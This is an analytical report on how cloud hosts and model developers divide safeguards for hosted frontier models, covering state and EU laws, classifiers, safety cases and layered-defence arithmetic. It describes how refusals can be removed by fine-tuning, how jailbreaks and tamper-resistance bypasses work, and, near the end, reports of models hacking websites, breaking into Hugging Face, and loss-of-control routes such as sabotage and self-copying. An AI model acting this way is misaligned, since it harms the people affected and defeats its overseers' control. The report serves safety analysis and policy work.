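Businesses often use a model through a cloud company that had no part in training it. AWS offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and others on Bedrock alongside Amazon's own, and Microsoft and Google run similar catalogues. All three hosts publish safety frameworks, but they wrote them as model developers. If a hosted model is dangerous, its safeguards may depend on the developer's framework, a contract between the two companies, or a filter that the customer can leave turned off.

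### Frameworks for a company's own models

In its entries on loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft says its framework "governs first party frontier model development". Its early screening covers models that fall under the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York. It also covers any model, including another company's, that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes, meaning with more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

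Very little fine-tuning comes close to this. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly one 550,000th of Microsoft's default limit. Yet a few dozen harmful examples, far less than 10 million tokens, can be enough to undo trained refusals. The limit is a sensible test of whether fine-tuning might have given a model new abilities, but a poor test of whether it has removed safeguards. It also applies only when Microsoft does the fine-tuning, not when a customer does.

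Amazon limits its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company assesses and mitigates risks from "our models". None of the three companies promises in these passages to test an unmodified model from another developer against its own thresholds.

Hosting other developers' models could weaken the case for safeguards on a company's own. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. A poorly protected model in Google's catalogue would presumably count as publicly available, so hosting one could help justify weaker safeguards on Gemini.

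### Whom the laws bind

California's SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of models using more than a certain amount of computing power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A company that only serves someone else's model has done neither. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation, but it did not mention hosts in that passage.

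New York takes the same approach. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework with thresholds and mitigations for its own frontier models. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

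The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, which is what a host does. But the main duties fall on developers, so a host could deploy a model without having to write a framework for it. A less clear clause penalises "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A host might therefore need to check that the developer had filed one, but this duty would not cover safeguards.

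This division can delay incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving its models within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the evidence is in a host's logs, the 72 hours don't start until someone tells the developer. The Act also lets a large developer argue that another company was responsible for the harm, so a host with no duty to report could still be blamed.

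The European Union places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that hosts a model unchanged therefore does not become a provider under this test. Microsoft adopted the same fraction when it aligned its framework with these laws.

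CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the laws and bills up to June 2026 and finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A company that only hosts models therefore has no duty under these state laws or the EU's model rules to test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, or to add safeguards if it has. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have such duties for models they train, but those duties don't extend to every model they host.

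### Claude on other companies' clouds

Anthropic keeps control of most of Claude's safeguards when another company sells access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options for customers. Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's infrastructure under "Hosted on Azure" and on its own under "Hosted on Anthropic". Fable and Mythos, the most dangerous Claude models, are available only through the second option, so Microsoft handles the catalogue listing, login and billing, while Anthropic runs the models.

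If the model runs on Azure, any flagged prompts and answers that Anthropic keeps for review stay on Azure. Classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic could compare them there with scores from other clouds, but it doesn't describe doing so.

Foundry also changes some of the controls around the model. Mythos customers must use login tokens that typically expire after an hour, instead of an API key that a thief might use for months. But Foundry doesn't support the automatic fallback that sends a blocked Fable request to a weaker model. Customers have to build it themselves, so a false positive is more likely to leave an honest user with no answer.

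On Bedrock, Anthropic's classifiers still screen requests to Fable, but AWS now handles the human review. The earlier June terms sent the data to Anthropic, and Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complained that Amazon had gone from a neutral broker to a "passthrough". The newer arrangement addresses that complaint, but Anthropic can no longer read what its classifiers flag on Bedrock. If a new jailbreak appears there first, Anthropic depends on Amazon's reviewers to recognise it and pass on enough detail to fix it.

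Amazon has the expertise to do this. According to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its researchers reported the June bypass of Fable 5, and its AI red team then worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. Amazon's security chief wrote that the new guardrails further reduced the risk of misuse. This technical assessment supports Anthropic's claims, though Amazon has a financial interest in the model.

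The developer can also withdraw a model from a host. InfoQ reported that on 12 June, after the government's order, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, while Opus 4.8 and other models stayed available. Revoking access worked because customers never had the weights.

### OpenAI's models on other companies' clouds

Hosts run more of the controls around OpenAI's models. On Azure, Microsoft runs both the content filter and the abuse monitoring. On Bedrock, AWS processes the flagged traffic automatically and doesn't share it with OpenAI. The refusals OpenAI trained into the weights apply on both clouds, but OpenAI has much less direct evidence of misuse there than on its own service.

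OpenAI's models are now reaching Google's cloud too. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that selected customers could try several, including GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google processes the requests and promises to keep customers' data within set boundaries. Pogorelec describes billing and data handling but doesn't identify who runs the safety filters or investigates misuse, which matters more than billing for a model at that threshold.

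The table compares the arrangements.

| Model and cloud | Main checks outside the weights | Traffic kept for abuse detection | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Foundry | Anthropic's classifiers | All, by default | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | Anthropic's classifiers, Amazon's monitoring | All, by default | Amazon |
| OpenAI's closed models on Azure | Microsoft's filters and monitoring | Depends on the model and customer | Microsoft |
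| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Amazon's monitoring, optional filter | Flagged traffic, unless exempt | Automated systems |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock | Optional filter, general abuse detection | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's other models | No model-specific review |

The last row concerns open-weight models. AWS retains suspicious requests to OpenAI's other models but exempts four open-weight ones by name, two of them general models and two that OpenAI designed to classify harmful content. The exemption is understandable, since a careful attacker could run an open-weight model privately, but it means that AWS loses evidence about careless attackers.

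### Why a hosted guardrail cannot protect downloaded weights

A host can put a filter around an open-weight model, as it can with any other model. But the filter is a separate program on the host's servers, and the file that the developer publishes contains only the model. Someone who downloads the file can run it with no filter, log or account, either on their own computers or on chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company might never see the prompts.

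If a developer discovers after release that its open-weight model has crossed a capability threshold, hosts can remove the model from their catalogues, but people who already have the weights can keep using them. Repairing a hosted classifier likewise has no effect on copies run outside the platform.

The guardrail on the hosted copy still has some value, because the largest open-weight models need many expensive chips and a hosted service is much easier to use. The guardrail could stop an impulsive user or someone without the skills to set up a server. But anyone prepared to spend weeks on a weapon has a strong reason to learn those skills or choose a host with weaker controls. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to start with what an attacker can do with the weights, and treat the host's guardrail as a minor addition.

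### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can undo this by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. The examples don't have to teach the model any new biology or hacking, because it only has to stop refusing to use what it learned earlier.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, though less severely, so a customer might make a model less safe without intending to.

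If the customer fine-tunes and runs the model on the host's platform, the host can respond by screening the training examples and testing the result, as Anthropic does, and by monitoring the traffic. According to an older description of Bedrock's abuse detection, from April 2026, AWS might use automated classifiers to check customers' fine-tuned models. Amazon also monitors customised versions of its Nova models that customers run on SageMaker, another of its cloud services, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. That monitoring is fully automated, with no human review. It could catch some misuse of a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but only while the model stays on Amazon's service.

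### Removing the knowledge before training

Developers can filter training data to try to limit the dangerous knowledge that an attacker could unlock by removing a model's refusals. In the most relevant test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their filter worked in stages, like Anthropic's cascade of classifiers, and accounted for less than 1% of the total training compute.

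The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. This resistance held for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier defences applied after training withstood.

This is a large improvement, but such an attack needs little computing. By the estimate above, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single high-end AI chip could complete in less than a day. An amateur would have more trouble finding 300 million tokens of useful text. A well-funded laboratory could probably assemble more, and might not need the model's help.

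O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who depend on the model for the facts, and less against people who can find the facts elsewhere but need help understanding them.

Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about CBRN weapons and reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

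(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

They saw no significant loss on ordinary tasks. Both studies used models much less capable than today's best. A stronger model might infer some of the missing information from the general science left in its training data, so neither study shows that filtering would keep a frontier model below a threshold.

Filtering is also harder to apply to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing particular viruses without making the model much worse at writing emails, but the knowledge needed to find security flaws overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair software. A host can't filter the training data of a finished model, so it can only ask what the developer removed.

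### Making weights hard to retrain

Tamper resistance is a different approach, in which a developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore a dangerous ability. One such method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in its designers' tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, such as different fine-tuning settings, could defeat the protection.

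That result matters for any claim that weights are tamper-resistant. The defender can test only a limited set of attacks, while the attacker can keep trying others after the release. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem for hosted models, but there the developer can repair the classifier, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the safeguards in copies that are already released.

Amazon includes resistance to malicious fine-tuning among its safeguards, but its framework doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a model must withstand. A useful commitment would state the number of examples, the computing budget and the kinds of attack, so that outsiders could repeat the test.

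### Threshold tests for open-weight models

A developer can instead measure how dangerous the model becomes when someone tries to make it dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used tasks that involved web browsing for the biology training and hacking exercises for the cybersecurity training.

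Even after this, the model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the weights. This is the right kind of test because it doesn't rely on any safeguard that an attacker could remove. Its result still depends on OpenAI having tried as hard as a capable attacker would, and on attackers not finding better methods later.

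Amazon's Ergo, whose weights the company released in December 2026, is a harder case for a framework built around hosted products. Amazon's framework can apply to Ergo in a way that it wouldn't to another company's open model, because Amazon developed Ergo. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Three of the safeguards Amazon lists would stay with a downloaded copy of Ergo: data filtering, alignment training and resistance to fine-tuning. Amazon's runtime filters would not, and its incident response team could fix only the copies that Amazon serves.

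The most important evaluation for Ergo is therefore one that includes hostile fine-tuning. If the model stays below the thresholds after that, Amazon's framework requires no extra safeguards. Otherwise, Amazon would have to show that protections inside the weights were sufficient on their own, since filters on Bedrock could not prevent malicious actors from eliciting the capability elsewhere. Google, by contrast, can accept security below its recommended level if it judges that the benefits of releasing weights outweigh the risks. This makes the tradeoff more explicit, but gives Google considerable discretion.

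### Host filters around weak refusals

R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a documented example of a model with weak protections of its own. CAISI reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The test measured refusals, so it doesn't establish whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

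In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek researchers Guo, Yang and colleagues rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to an early version of GPT-4o. They rated it as superior when combined with the external risk control system that DeepSeek used on its own service. People who downloaded the weights got the model without that system.

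A host can add its own filter. When Microsoft offered DeepSeek R1 on Azure in January 2025, it turned on its content filter by default. The filter gave ordinary businesses more protection than the model alone, particularly against hateful or violent text. It doesn't meet the standard for a required safeguard, because customers could turn it off.

The same issue arises with xAI's Grok, whose weights are closed. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on Azure in May 2025, and *xAI's Grok 3 comes to Microsoft Azure* (Wiggers, 2025) describes that version as more locked down than Grok on the social network X. The article reports no test results with and without Microsoft's controls, so it is evidence that a host can change what users get, but it can't be used to estimate how much misuse Microsoft prevented.

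Microsoft has the means to produce such an estimate. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how it tested its own image generator, MAI-Image-1. Microsoft first tested the model without outside guardrails and found that jailbreaks could produce some harmful images. It then turned on prompt and image filters, attacked the combined system, added detectors for the cases that got through, and tested again. Finally, it made the filter stricter for images that might include children and accepted more false positives. The report gives few figures, and image generators aren't the main concern of capability thresholds. But the same sequence would work for another company's language model and would show what the host's filter contributed.

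### The developer's knowledge and the host's view

Hosts have a reasonable argument for leaving threshold decisions to developers. The developer knows what is in the training data, has tested versions of the model without refusals, and can build probes that read its internal calculations. It can also compare a new model with its predecessors. A host with hundreds of models would struggle to repeat this work for each one, and might reach worse conclusions. AWS notes that built-in protections vary between model families and even between versions within a family, so a host that applied the same filter to every model could easily misjudge what each one needed.

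But knowing the model doesn't tell a developer who is misusing it. On Bedrock, only Amazon holds the stored conversations. Amazon also knows which accounts share a payment method or network address, and can suspend them. A developer could write an excellent classifier and still miss an attack that only becomes clear from those records. The case for relying on the host is weaker on Foundry, where Anthropic runs the service and reviews flagged traffic itself. It is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer sees nothing that happens on the host's servers and may have no contract with the host.

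These positions are easy to reconcile for a closed model. The developer can decide what the safeguards must achieve and supply the specialised classifiers, while the host handles the work that depends on accounts and stored traffic. The contract could require the host to report suspected jailbreaks within a fixed time and to let the developer test the service in the form customers receive. Anthropic's 2025 rules moved in this direction by requiring documentation for partner platforms.

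A host can accomplish less with open-weight models, because even if it refused to list a model that had crossed a threshold, or insisted on a locked filter, the weights would remain available elsewhere. The strongest objection to a legal duty on hosts is that it would burden responsible ones while determined attackers downloaded the weights. A narrow duty would still be worthwhile for models that are too large for most people to run, since hosting gives many more people access to them. Before listing such a model, a host could ask for the developer's threshold evaluation, including results after hostile fine-tuning, and run its own test if the developer had none.

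## Judging whether the layers together are enough

A threshold evaluation shows what a model can do, but not whether the protections around it are sufficient. To judge whether they are, a company has to describe who might cause harm and how, estimate how much the model would help those people with and without safeguards, and decide how much remaining risk to accept.

Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An inability case is the argument that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. That argument fails once the model reaches a threshold, so the developer then needs a case based on its mitigations. The environment matters for hosted models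 because a case for Claude on Anthropic's own service doesn't automatically hold on Bedrock, where Amazon reviews the flagged traffic.

### Five steps for testing safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describe how a developer could assemble the evidence.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
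2. List the safeguards. System safeguards limit what someone with access can get from the model, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep all of these protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, and have outsiders produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will develop new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

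Trained refusals and classifiers both fit the definition of a system safeguard, so the principles don't favour either. The principles also don't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether 50 hours of work per jailbreak is enough.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert red-team results into an estimate of risk. Its hypothetical developer protects an AI assistant with trained refusals, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily repairs. The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't increase the expected harm from novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, by more than a chosen amount, T.

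The developer first measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's), and the developer records the hours spent.
3. The service tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines the size of the penalty.
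4. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how many hours of evasion a given number of answers requires.

Testing bans separately is sensible, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time finding jailbreaks. The red team is also meant to be stronger than real novices, so its members have relevant skills, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer.

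An uplift model then turns hours into harm. Uplift, U, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk if nobody had deployed it:

U = R_post − R_none

Each risk has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
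| f(t) | How long novices are willing to keep trying | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red-teaming |

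The calculation uses p_none for R_none and p_post for R_post. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, which appears to be a misprint, since it contradicts the definitions.) The developer gets p_post by shifting the curve for the unprotected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, a novice who has had r requests answered is as likely to succeed with safeguards as without them, but takes E(r) longer to get those answers. Safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before they get them.

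Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year attempt an attack, each tries for ten weeks, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Each week of work adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.01 points with an unprotected assistant. The expected toll is one death a year without the assistant and ten with the unprotected one, so the unprotected uplift is nine deaths a year.

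If evading the safeguards takes three hours for every hour of useful work, ten weeks of effort achieve only what two and a half weeks did before. The expected toll falls to 2.5 deaths and the uplift to 1.5, which would be acceptable if T were 2. But if a novice can spend one week finding a universal jailbreak and then use the assistant freely, nine useful weeks remain. The expected toll is then nine deaths and the uplift is eight, so the safeguards have accomplished very little.

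As the example shows, the average of 50 hours per universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge is hard to interpret without knowing whether attackers spend that time only once or have to spend further hours on each new question.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Red-teaming can improve the estimate of E(r), but not the estimate of how many people want to build a weapon, and doubling that number doubles the uplift. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, whereas a real attacker could skip the hardest questions or find those answers elsewhere. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on. A developer claiming low uplift would have to reveal whether this came from strong safeguards or from a belief that few people would try.

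### Keeping the case true after release

The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. They leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for this kind of response.

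The case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. One piece of evidence offered for this is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That may be true of a developer's own chat service, but it is false of an optional cloud filter, which any customer can leave off.

Developers can remove safeguards too. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, much longer than the three months in the simulation. According to Constantin, many of the vendors that supplied the contractors had screening too weak to stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report during this period without having considered the platforms as a source of risk. It later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said it was now more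 likely that similar problems existed undetected. A safety case can therefore reach the wrong conclusion by leaving out one product, even if it is correct about all the products it covers.

### The arithmetic of combined layers

Developers often defend their safeguards by pointing to the number of layers. Suppose a service has three layers, each of which stops 90% of attempts on its own. If they fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with this probability:

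0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But the layers may share a weakness. If whatever beats the first layer also beats each of the others half the time, the result is 25 times as high:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Layers | Success per attempt | In 50 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
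|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Two independent layers | 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 2.5% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

Banning an attacker after 50 attempts, instead of allowing 1,000, lowers their chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to 5%. Someone who can open 20 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so the ban is only as effective as the identity check that stops people from opening more accounts. Switching off one of three independent layers makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, so a customer's settings matter even if the other layers are strong.

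Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are unrelated. A tester can avoid assuming this by measuring how often each layer stops the attacks that got past the previous ones. Sharma and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for the first Constitutional Classifiers by running the same red-team prompts against versions of the system with successive layers added.

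The table covers single successes, but one useful answer is not enough to build a weapon. If an attacker needed 30 answers and each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, getting all 30 would take about 30,000 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak would avoid most of those attempts, because the same technique would keep producing answers.

One fault can also disable several layers at once, as the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms did. Suppose such a fault affects 1% of traffic and the three independent layers work normally the rest of the time. About 1.1% of attempts would succeed, and improving the layers could not bring this below 1%.

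The Frontier Model Forum recognises the need to test controls both separately and together. Testing a control separately helps locate its faults, while testing the whole system can expose problems that arise between controls that each work properly. Some developers have also begun to use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the estimated risk changes. In the layered example, this would show that the overlap between layers matters more than a small improvement in any one of them.

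### Seven routes and no total

Anthropic's 2025 case for its ASL-3 safeguards doesn't calculate an expected harm. Anthropic instead considered seven ways in which an attacker could get sustained help with a weapon:

- using a publicly known universal jailbreak
- discovering a private one
- buying one, for instance on the black market
- exploiting a trusted customer's exemption
- stealing the model's weights for private use
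- using a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available
- asking harmless-looking questions that add up to real help

Anthropic considered a public jailbreak the most likely route and estimated how often one would be available. It judged each of the other six routes unlikely. That may be right, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is higher than the chance of any single one. If each had a 5% chance in a given year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. Anthropic gives no probabilities for the six, so readers can't calculate the combined chance from its figures.

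A rough number could help in judging the black-market argument. Anthropic expected sellers to face competition from its bounty programme, which paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with up to $30,000, who could outbid the programme. Their hypothetical developer deals with this by buying jailbreaks itself whenever a novice could afford them.

Anthropic's main analysis also excludes attackers who need only brief help. Anthropic believes its classifiers reduce this risk too, but says it is harder to be sure. Its case is qualitative, which is more honest than inventing a probability, and it states its exclusions openly. But nobody can tell how much worse the evidence would have to get before the conclusion changed.

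### Who accepts the remaining risk

No set of safeguards removes all the risk, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a developer in an industry such as aviation documents everything it has done to reduce a risk, and a designated "risk owner" either accepts what remains or pays for further work. At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make this decision. They receive a recommendation with an argument that the model's risk is low or medium after mitigation and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

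Google DeepMind lists more of the factors it weighs than other developers do, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its safety cases can cover the scale of a deployment, past incidents and the chance that someone circumvents or deactivates the mitigations. The last factor is especially relevant to platform guardrails.

In each case the company that profits from the release also decides to accept the risk, while much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and then judge their own mitigations sufficient. It acknowledges that practice is improving, and treats model-level safeguards as necessary but insufficient.

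Anthropic recently changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could significantly help attackers. Constantin reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The company relaxed the threshold at about the time its models might have met the old one, though the new wording may describe the danger more precisely. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi argues that companies should need very strong reasons to loosen a rule in response to a pending event.

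Outside review can help judge whether the layers are enough. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk by automating research. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support that argument. The review did not concern customer misuse, but a similar one could examine an argument about misuse risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review of the company's Risk Reports but had not done so for the August report.

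### What Amazon has published

Of the three large hosts, Amazon has come closest to publishing such a case, with its evaluations of its own Nova models. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the model's capabilities in CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They judged it below all three thresholds and safe to release.

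The biology results are more informative about the safeguards than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Nova Premier 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. The model refused 17% and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The evaluation reports this as a 61% failure rate. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model's ability was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

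Amazon's framework didn't require extra safeguards for a model below the threshold, so the failures didn't break any commitment. But they suggest the existing protections would have been a poor basis for releasing a more capable model.

The published evaluation also doesn't separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards, although Amazon's framework does. In one hacking exercise, a content filter stopped Nova Premier before it wrote the final attack code. METR, which reviewed the research tests, found that filters had been running during some of them and recommended repeating those tests with the safeguards disabled. With filters on, a low score could mean that the model lacked an ability or that a filter hid it.

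Amazon used a much larger study for a later model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys tested the model with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its platform guardrails, improving its filters and monitoring for those topics. The paper reports no results from a repeat test, so it doesn't show how much of the uplift the new filters removed.

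Neither evaluation tests what happens when a customer changes the settings, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't appear to have published such a test for any hosted language model. Microsoft's tests of its image generator with and without filters come closest. A host could run the same attacks with its default settings, with the loosest settings available without approval, and through an agent whose guardrail replaces the model's. The safety case should use the worst result, because an attacker can choose the configuration.

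### Misuse by customers

Guardrails on customers' requests are best suited to thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger starts with a person asking for help. A classifier can detect the request, and investigators can suspend the account that sent it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company found and stopped this way. All but one of the report's misuse cases involved models less powerful than Fable and Mythos. The cases show that detection sometimes works, but they can't show how many attackers escaped it.

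Biological weapons fit Clymer and colleagues' method better than cyberattacks do. An amateur probably needs weeks or months of help to build one, which gives the developer time to repair a jailbreak. Cyberattacks can take many forms, so a fixed set of test requests may miss important ones, and a single working exploit can cause harm before anyone responds. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are unusually easy to get answered or unusually close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get answers to those, they probably can't get answers to harder ones.

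### Danger without a malicious customer

Other thresholds concern what a model does for its developer or on its own initiative. Amazon's covers a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. A classifier can stop customers from using a model for this, and Fable 5 has one for frontier AI development, but such a classifier doesn't restrict the developer's own use, which may be the larger concern. Constantin reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Anthropic's most capable model in August, Model 2, was for internal use only, so there were no customer requests for a classifier to block.

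A safeguard applied at public release also comes too late to cover internal use before then. When METR assessed Nova 2.0 Lite for automated research, Amazon gave METR information that put an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public deployment. This delay is useful for evaluators to ask about because a dangerous model could speed up research for months before any customer had access to it.

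In a loss of control, the danger comes from the model's own conduct. Anthropic's August report lists eight ways this could happen, according to thezvi, including hiding flaws in code, tampering with the training data of future models and copying itself outside the company. An innocent request from an employee could set off any of them, so checking the request for malice would not help. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, and no customer had asked it to break in.

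| Threshold | Where the danger starts | What customer guardrails can do | Other controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Usually a user's request | Block answers, find patterns, suspend accounts | Security for the weights |
| Cyberattacks | A user's request, or an agent exceeding its task | Block some requests, but often can't tell who has permission | Vetting, limits on the agent's access |
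| Automated AI research | Often the developer's own use | Restrict outside customers | Limits and monitoring inside the company |
| Loss of control | The model's own conduct | Very little | Alignment training, sandboxing, monitoring of actions |

Some of the controls in the last column are also outside the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes sandboxes with limited network access, human approval before a model runs code, and time limits on autonomous work. These can contain a model even if its training has failed, but they have to cover the model's actions as well as its users' words, and someone has to check that they work. Thezvi notes that one of Anthropic's evaluations had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, which the company discovered only in a later review. In three incidents, models had hacked real websites.

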